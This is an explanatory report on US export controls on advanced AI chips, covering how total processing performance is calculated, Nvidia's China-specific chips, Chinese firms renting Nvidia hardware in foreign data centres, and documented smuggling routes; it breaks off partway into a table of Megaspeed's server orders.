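# Chinese firms' access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and the difficulty of comparing China's own AI chips

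## AI chips, rented computing and US export controls: the basics

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, an American company. Chinese AI developers have made up part of the shortfall by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which US law left largely unregulated until November 2026. They also buy Chinese-designed chips, especially the Ascend line from the technology company Huawei. Assessing either source requires some knowledge of what these chips do, which intermediaries provide access to them, and which transactions US export law covers.

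### What an accelerator does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and nearly all the computation needed to run it is multiplying and adding tables of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for that arithmetic, with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the chip that others are usually compared with.

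The word "chip" can mean either one piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys, as the research group Epoch AI points out. A package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store an AI model's weights and deliver them quickly to the logic dies. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so newer designs join several. Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM into one package.

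Developers use accelerators for training and inference. In training, software runs through an enormous body of text or other data, measures how far off the model's predictions are, and adjusts the model's weights, repeating this for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), divide inference into two phases in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In prefill, the chip processes all the user's text at once, which resembles training, and processor speed is often the limit. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and memory is usually the limit.

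A worked example in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) shows why. It calculates output speed from the size of the model and the speed of the chip's memory, without using the speed of the arithmetic units. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 38 gigabytes, and the chip must read roughly all of it from memory to produce each token. The H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough to produce about 90 tokens a second for a single user. Apple's M4 Max, a processor for personal computers with memory about an eighth as fast, produces 10 or 11.

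Those units are idle most of the time. According to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025), the H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 295 operations for every byte it reads from memory. In decode for one user, each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak. Operators improve on this by batching, which means serving many users each time the chip reads the weights. Batching has limits because each conversation also needs its own store of intermediate results in memory, and that store grows with the length of the text. The imbalance grew between 2012 and 2022, when the speed of Nvidia's processors on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and the speed of their memory only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson.

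Links between chips matter because the largest models do not fit into one accelerator's memory. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which must keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights so that they all work on the same model. This traffic comes in bursts, and chips do no useful work while they wait for it. Inference on a large model also uses several chips, but the messages are small and frequent, so keeping delays short matters more than how much data a link can carry.

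A chip can therefore be strong at one job and mediocre at another. In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025) announced two versions of the Ascend 950, one with cheaper memory for prefill and one with faster memory for decode and training.

### Who is who in rented computing

Few companies that train or run AI models own their whole supply chain. A chip company such as Nvidia designs the accelerator and usually has a specialised factory, or foundry, manufacture it. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A server maker builds the accelerators into servers. A data-centre owner provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud operator installs the servers, runs them and rents out access over a network. The customer sends in programs and data and gets back results or a trained model, but never has physical possession of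 the chips.

One company may fill several of these roles. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, builds them into large linked systems and rents those systems out through Huawei Cloud. In other cases, firms in different countries fill the roles. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a December 2025 deal in which Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The chip designer is American, the cloud operator is Japanese and the customer is Chinese. Another company may own the building, since many data centres offer co-location, leasing out space, power and cooling for servers that other firms own.

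Tan considers renting chips through the cloud more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for most commercial uses. The exceptions are applications such as autonomous weapons, where the chip has to be physically present.

### How US export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that those rules would otherwise forbid. Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports*.

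The Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled product a classification number, and the main entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. BIS decides which chips fall under it by a measure called total processing performance, which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Many ordinary goods are not on the list, and exporters can usually ship those without a licence.

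When a licence is required, the outcome depends largely on BIS's review policy. BIS may consider applications case by case, which leaves the outcome open, or under a "presumption of denial", which means it will refuse unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Some lawyers regard the presumption as effectively a ban, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

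An American-made item, such as a chip, remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the country, however many times it is resold. Sending it from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to Malaysia, is a reexport. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, as defined in § 734.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A Malaysian firm makes such a transfer if it sells its servers to another firm in Malaysia, and may also make one if it keeps them but puts them to a new use. Reexports and in-country transfers can both need a US licence, even if no American takes part.

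The rules also cover some goods made outside the United States. This matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. A foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also do so if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools or design software, so this rule gives the US government some control over most of the world's leading chips.

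BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and China, with Hong Kong treated as part of China. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. The rules also depend on where the buyer is headquartered, not just where the chips are delivered. A company needs a licence to receive an advanced AI chip, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence.

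The Entity List names companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. In most cases, anyone supplying them needs a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that are not on the control list. Its weakness is that it covers only the firms and subsidiaries it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020, when Huawei was already on the list. BIS did not list Honor separately, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. In 2025 BIS extended the controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms. China retaliated with restrictions on rare earths, and the two governments then agreed a one-year truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) therefore suspended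 this change until 9 November 2026 and left open the possibility of suspending it again.

BIS built up its controls on AI chips in the following steps, with one large reversal on the way:

- October 2022: BIS put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the control list and required a licence to send them to China.
- October 2023: With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency redrew the technical limits, which Nvidia had met with chips designed to fall just below them, and widened the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad.
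- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, then its second-best AI chip, and of similar products.
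- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered firms with large amounts of computing power from a distance.

### Why Huawei has its own chips made in China

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018 and the more powerful Ascend 910 in 2019, so it was designing accelerators before Washington restricted Nvidia's sales to China. Sanctions better explain where Huawei has its chips made. In May 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to cover any firm using American technology or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, which ended Huawei's lawful access to TSMC. Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines. According to Epoch AI's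 figures, SMIC's process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation.

Even after Huawei's break with TSMC, its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. China Daily quotes Xu as saying that a single Huawei chip "still lags behind Nvidia's" because of US sanctions, which cut the company off from the Taiwanese foundry. His remedy, which Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) also reports, is to link large numbers of weaker chips so that together they do the work of fewer strong ones. This approach fits government policy, as Beijing has sought a self-sufficient chip industry since 2014.

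US export controls can apply even to these chips. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed the Ascend line in breach of those controls, and it warned that companies using the chips could also be violating them.

Renting Nvidia chips abroad and buying Chinese chips at home are partial substitutes, since a developer with access to enough Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Japan has less need for Huawei's Ascend chips. The computing power available to Chinese AI developers therefore depends on who can use restricted chips remotely and how good the domestic alternatives are.

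## How the rules measure a chip's performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to decide which chips, from any maker, need a licence. Since October 2023 it has done this mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can calculate from a chip's data sheet. It also requires licence applicants to add up the TPP of everything they want to ship, and its November 2026 rule on remote access sets the threshold for data centres at 12 million TPP.

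### The formula

The control list entry for AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints in full, defines the measure as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip could in theory perform each second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the operations-per-second figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the length of the longest number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its total is the sum of theirs.

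The 2 is in the formula because the October 2022 rule limited "operations" without defining them. Companies complained that they could do the calculation in more than one way, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two would have halved a chip's score.

TPP includes bit length because chipmakers quote a different speed for each number format. FP16 uses 16 bits to store a number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the number of bits makes each number less precise, but typically lets a chip process twice as many per second. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels out this difference. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

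The calculation can give different results for different number formats, in which case the highest counts. Nvidia's preliminary figures for its Rubin generation are 4,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 64,000, and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, which gives 140,000. On these figures, Rubin's TPP is at least 140,000.

TPP also uses only "dense" speeds, which a chip reaches when it computes every value. Nvidia's chips can skip half the values in suitably prepared, or "sparse", tables of numbers, and Nvidia's data sheets often list the sparse speed first, which is usually double the dense speed.

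### Three Nvidia chips

For the H100, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion FP16 operations a second with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The FP8 figure leads to the same result. The chip performs only 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, and that would give a TPP of 4,288. The rules count the highest result; otherwise, the choice of format would determine whether the H100 was above or below 4,800.

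The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* both list its speed as 148 trillion FP16 operations a second, which works out to a TPP of 2,368.

The B200 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation. According to Nvidia's data sheet (Nvidia, 2026), a server with eight B200s performs 36,000 trillion dense FP8 operations a second. Each chip therefore performs 4,500 trillion and has a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia's product page for the same server gives only the sparse FP8 figure, 72,000 trillion, and using it would double the calculated TPP.

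| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory speed (GB a second) | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | 400 W |
| H100 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 3,350 | 700 W |
| H200 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 | 700 W |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 W |

### Performance density and the 2023 thresholds

Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by buying more chips that are each a little weaker. In October 2023 BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

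The H100's density is about 19.4, based on the die area of 814 square millimetres that EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* gives for the same die. If a maker cut the design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960 but the same density.

The thresholds have two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
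| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The quarter-size chips would fall into the upper tier under the second criterion. The maker would have to divide the H100 into ten chips for each to score below 1,600 and fall outside the controls.

The lower tier was much less strict in 2023, when an exporter could send those chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS first and BIS raised no objection within 25 days. Both tiers exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempts most gaming graphics cards.

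The rule relies on makers' descriptions of their chips, taking the highest speed given in the maker's literature. A designer who wanted a foundry to produce a controlled chip would have a reason to understate that speed. Under the January 2025 rules, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and the customer's word is not enough to show otherwise. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can vouch for the TPP and density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the die used in the H100 and H200. It may estimate the package's count from the die area and the manufacturing process.

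### Chips made to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the limits as 4,800 for processing and 600 gigabytes a second for links. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both, so Nvidia could keep the processing power and slow the links. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second for the A800, Nvidia's substitute for the older A100. The H800 replaced the H100 in the same way.

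One option for BIS was to control processing power alone. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described this in CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* as simpler than finding the right combination of processing power and link speed. But it would also restrict less powerful chips, possibly including those for video games. The 2023 rule came close to this approach. It replaced the link limit with TPP and density, and so covered the A800 and H800, along with one gaming card, the RTX 4090.

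Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. If its die is the same size as the H100's, its density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia could have reached the same TPP with a much smaller die, but the density would have been too high. According to Wccftech, only 78 of the die's 144 processing blocks are active. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the speed of the A800's, because the new thresholds no longer covered link speed.

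### The H20 as a test of the measure

By total processing performance (TPP), the H20 has 15% of the H100's performance. It can still be the better chip for producing text, because its memory is 19% faster and memory speed usually limits how fast a chip generates text. For a single user, a model that takes up 38 gigabytes could produce at most about 105 tokens a second on an H20, compared with about 90 on an H100. Before mass production of the H20 began, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* put its advantage in running language models at over 20%, which is close to what the memory speeds alone would suggest.

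The H20's advantage over the H100 shrinks as more people use the chip at once. With 16-bit weights, each user adds roughly one operation for every byte the chip reads. The H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic units are fully occupied at about 37 users. The H100 can perform 295 and overtakes the H20 at around 44 users. This simple calculation leaves out the memory traffic from each user's conversation, which favours the H20 when the texts are long. Processing speed matters much more in training and in prefill, when the model reads the user's text, and nearly seven H20s would be needed to match the peak speed of one H100.

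TPP is therefore a fair guide to the H20's performance in training but a poor one to its performance in decode. This is unlikely to be unique to the H20. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched through possible chip designs that would comply with the US rules. Their best designs were 27% faster than a restricted chip in decode, but only 4% faster in prefill. They also found that combining theoretical computing power with limits on other design features predicted a chip's performance on real work far better than theoretical computing power alone.

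### What TPP leaves out

TPP does not account for memory, so the H100 and H200, which have the same logic die, have the same TPP. The H200 has more memory, and Nvidia gives its memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes a second, 43% above the H100's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers the H200 better for inference because of its memory.

TPP also doesn't measure the links between chips. Performance density makes it harder to replace one strong chip with several small ones, but it does little to stop firms from connecting many H20s with fast links. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that Chinese firms were probably already building such systems, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The institute gave the example of Tencent, which it said had installed H20s at a site for training a large model and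 had very probably broken a separate US rule on supercomputers by doing so.

A chip's power draw affects how much computing a data centre can do with the electricity it has. The B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, according to Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, and delivers 36 units of TPP per watt, compared with about 23 for the H100 and 6 for the H20. Software determines how much of a chip's peak performance a customer gets. TPP is calculated as if the arithmetic units were never idle, so two chips with the same score can do very different amounts of work if one has better programs for dividing up a job and moving data.

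US regulators had this problem with an earlier measure of computer performance, which they dropped in 2006 because it had not kept up with changes in computer design. It gave similar scores to machines built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised supercomputers that mattered far more for national security, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

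BIS has kept TPP for AI chips and added other limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result (Nvidia, 2026). The government began granting licences for some H20 sales that August, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the chip, according to the Institute for Progress.

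The January 2026 rule on H200 sales sets ceilings on both TPP and memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires applicants to state the chip's link speed, the amount of memory in the package and its peak power use. Before any chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm all these figures except power use.

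## Buying, smuggling and renting: which routes counted as exports

A chip's TPP matters legally only when someone exports, reexports or transfers the chip, which usually means that it moves or changes hands. A developer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia does not receive a chip. Until November 2026, the licence rules therefore depended mainly on who received the hardware rather than who used it.

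An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains how BIS had understood the word "export". Shipping hardware out of the United States was an export, and so was sending software abroad or letting someone abroad download it. Letting a foreigner use software that stayed on an American server did not count as an export, as long as the foreigner received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

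### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

Companies can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how its rules apply to their business, and BIS replies with an advisory opinion. The opinion that later mattered most for AI chips answered a question from October 2008 about "grid" and "cloud" computing, then fairly new ways for customers to store data or run programs on other people's machines. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

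A provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. When a foreign customer took away the results of a computation, the provider was not normally the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit. The customer could not be the exporter either, because BIS's definition requires an exporter to be in the United States. That left nobody clearly responsible for exporting the results, which in AI training means the finished model.

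Even under the opinion, a provider could be exporting if it sent the customer software, manuals or technical advice that was not publicly available. Americans also needed a licence for any service, including cloud computing, that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS's definition of knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service would assist such work.

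One existing rule did restrict remote use. It let exporters send some computers abroad without a licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS wrote that this condition still applied when a cloud provider received such a computer, but not if the provider spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which machine. A company renting 15,000 chips to a single customer would be unlikely to qualify for that exception.

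The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with online stores whose customers use an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. It applied the same reasoning, that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back while the software stays on the server. Some foreign governments could therefore use encryption software on an American server without a licence, even though sellers could not freely export it to them. DeButts (2014) counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services.

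Neither letter was a regulation or dealt with accelerators, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS still kept its position when it restricted AI chips in October 2022. By the following May, CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) had warned that Chinese firms might routinely rent chips abroad if the gap between the chips available in China and elsewhere grew.

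The Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict rentals without redefining "export". As Tan explains, it could attach conditions about remote users to chip export licences, but it had historically chosen not to. In January 2026, however, it made licences for H200 sales to China depend partly on the screening of remote users.

### Four routes to the same chip

A Chinese company that wanted restricted Nvidia chips had four main options, which the law treated very differently.

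| Route | Where the chips end up | Law before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase by the firm's foreign subsidiary | Outside China | Licence required since 17 November 2023 |
| Diversion | In China | Illegal, since by definition nobody has a licence |
| Rental from a non-Chinese company's data centre abroad | Outside China | No licence for the rental itself; the owner sometimes needed one to obtain the chips |
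| Rental from a data centre in the United States | In the United States | No licence for the rental, and no export when the owner bought the chips |

For a rental abroad, the law applied when the chips reached the data centre. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent could in practice buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, because BIS did not enforce a licence requirement for Malaysia. The operator could then rent the chips to a company in Beijing. An operator in a country with a licence requirement first had to get a licence from BIS, which could set conditions.

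BIS had less control over rentals inside the United States. Tan notes that selling chips to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. A Chinese firm could therefore rent from an American cloud operator or have its own American subsidiary build a data centre. The November 2026 rule left this route open, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026).

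### Foreign subsidiaries and the headquarters test

A multinational company can easily avoid a control based only on destination by having its chips delivered to an office in another country. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore made the licence requirement outside the United States also depend on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. This test covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

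The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. The rule required a licence to send the stronger tier of AI chips to any country, with exceptions for lower-risk buyers. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

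The rule would have affected remote access indirectly. When a foreign data centre needed a licence for its chips, BIS would have considered the country, the amount of computing power and the security requirements the recipient had accepted. BIS could therefore have set terms before the data centre had any computing power to rent out. The control on weights could also have applied to rentals inside the United States. A Chinese developer could have trained a model there, but would have needed a licence to take the weights to China if the model was advanced enough and its weights were unpublished.

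CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as closing gaps in cloud access, while Tan says it took limited steps to do so. Tan's description seems more accurate, because the rule covered the chips going into a data centre and the weights coming out, and its control on weights would not have applied to the many Chinese developers who publish theirs.

The Commerce Department had proposed a milder measure in January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model. This would have told the government who was renting without stopping them from renting. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the Trump and Biden administrations both proposed customer checks and treats the lack of them as a gap that Congress or regulators still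 need to fill.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026. Before then, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications needed for its non-enforcement policy to take effect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) treats this as a procedural irregularity that made no practical difference to exporters.

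### A year of doubt

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule made it unclear for a year whether the headquarters test still applied to the strongest chips. In 2023 BIS had written the test into § 744.23 of its regulations, which restricts particular users and uses. The Diffusion Rule moved the test for the stronger tier of chips, 3A090.a, into § 742.6 as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, a subsidiary in Malaysia could argue that its own licence requirement had lapsed too. The test for the weaker tier, 3A090.b, had stayed in § 744.23, so its status was clearer.

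The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered the question on Sunday 31 May 2026, in what *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) calls a rare weekend release. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says the licence requirement had applied throughout. BIS reasoned that it had stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule added, and that the headquarters test predated that rule. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

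The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres who were otherwise following the rules keep using, storing and servicing chips already in operation until further notice. This mattered because US rules also restrict dealings in goods known to have been exported unlawfully. Baker McKenzie points out that BIS did not define the term, which could cover several kinds of company.

A BIS spokesperson said the agency was clarifying requirements "that have been in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Critics thought the government had let Chinese firms buy freely for a year. Shortly before the guidance, an anonymous paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* likewise reported that the Commerce Department had itself created the loophole in May 2025.

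BIS's reading of the text is reasonable. Nvidia, the largest seller, was apparently not relying on the supposed gap either, since it told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter and that the guidance therefore did not affect it. But the critics have a point about enforcement. BIS took a year to answer publicly a question that decided whether large sales were lawful, and the need to reassure data-centre operators suggests that some subsidiaries had obtained chips without a licence. How many did so is unknown. Reuters quoted an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips, but from a single unnamed person in the supply chain.

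Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, raised a problem that the guidance did not address. He argued that foundries such as TSMC no longer had to take special care to check that the advanced chips they made were not for Chinese shell companies. This problem concerns chips that Chinese firms design for themselves, whereas the headquarters test mostly affects purchases of finished chips from companies such as Nvidia.

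### Diversion into China

Smuggling is hard to measure, but some of it leaves traces in public records. *Covert Compute*, a September 2026 study by the Washington research group C4ADS (2026), combined Chinese government procurement records with Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records. It identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China.

Universities and research institutes are one route to restricted chips. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), they bought at least 56 between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026 for about 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or roughly $30,000 a chip. The buyers often placed the chips inside much larger contracts covering many products and suppliers, which makes individual purchases hard for US officials to spot. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

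C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That sum would buy around 440 chips at the price the universities paid.

The remaining route depends on who owns the company buying the chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS reports that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This figure measures imports, not smuggling, so it cannot be added to the other two. Whether Megaspeed's business was legal depends on facts that are still in dispute. If its ultimate parent were headquartered in China, its purchases would have needed licences from November 2023. If someone had moved the chips on to China without a licence, that would be diversion. If neither was true and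 Megaspeed only rented the chips to Chinese customers, its business was lawful until November 2026. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the available documents and its procurement records cover about six months. Court cases support this. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. That is over 160 times the value of all the university purchases and shipments C4ADS documented. The study is good evidence that these channels exist and of how they work, but it cannot show how many chips reach China.

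Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, found a similar pattern in more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Costello used them to identify a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and state-owned firms. Many of the records openly named Nvidia products. Some of these were A800s and H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the October 2023 rule covered them. A later purchase of one of those chips does not prove smuggling, because a reseller might have imported the chip before the rule applied.

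### Hard cases

Suppose a Beijing company buys servers through its Singapore subsidiary and puts them in a building in Malaysia, where a local firm supplies only the space, electricity and cooling. The sale has needed a licence since November 2023 because a Chinese-headquartered firm receives the chips, regardless of who owns the building. If the Malaysian firm instead bought the same servers for the same building and rented all of them to the Beijing company for five years, the usual reading of the law until November 2026 was that nobody needed a licence.

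That reading is open to dispute. An in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end user, and a lawyer could argue that a data centre dedicated to one customer has a new end user. The November 2026 rule also contains claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", so operators that thought they were acting lawfully may still face questions about old contracts.

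If a Chinese company and a Japanese company each own half of a cloud operator headquartered in Singapore, it is also unclear which of them is the "ultimate parent", or whether both are. Baker McKenzie reports that lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. The May 2026 guidance does not settle this, and it adds to the doubt by referring at one point to entities with "ultimate parent companies" in the plural.

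A Chinese company's American subsidiary can buy chips in Virginia, install them there and let engineers in Beijing use them over the internet. The purchase is not an export, and the remote use is not one either under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion. But if the subsidiary ships the same servers to a sister company in Malaysia, it is exporting them to a Chinese-headquartered firm and needs a licence.

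## How offshore rentals have worked in practice

An offshore rental usually involves at least four companies. A cloud operator outside China buys servers containing Nvidia chips from a server maker, and leases space, power and cooling from a data-centre owner. A Chinese developer, sometimes through a subsidiary in Singapore, rents a set amount of computing power from the operator. Its engineers use the chips over a network. Until November 2026 the developer needed no US licence for this, because it never received a chip.

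Most of these contracts are private. The fullest public evidence concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose Nvidia imports C4ADS traced. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. They add up to about $13.3 billion, but the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. The records are therefore better evidence of how the parties arranged the business than of its size.

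### Who buys, houses and finances the chips

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government put on the Entity List in 2023. The main orders were:

| Order | Recorded price | Price per unit | Chips (estimate) |
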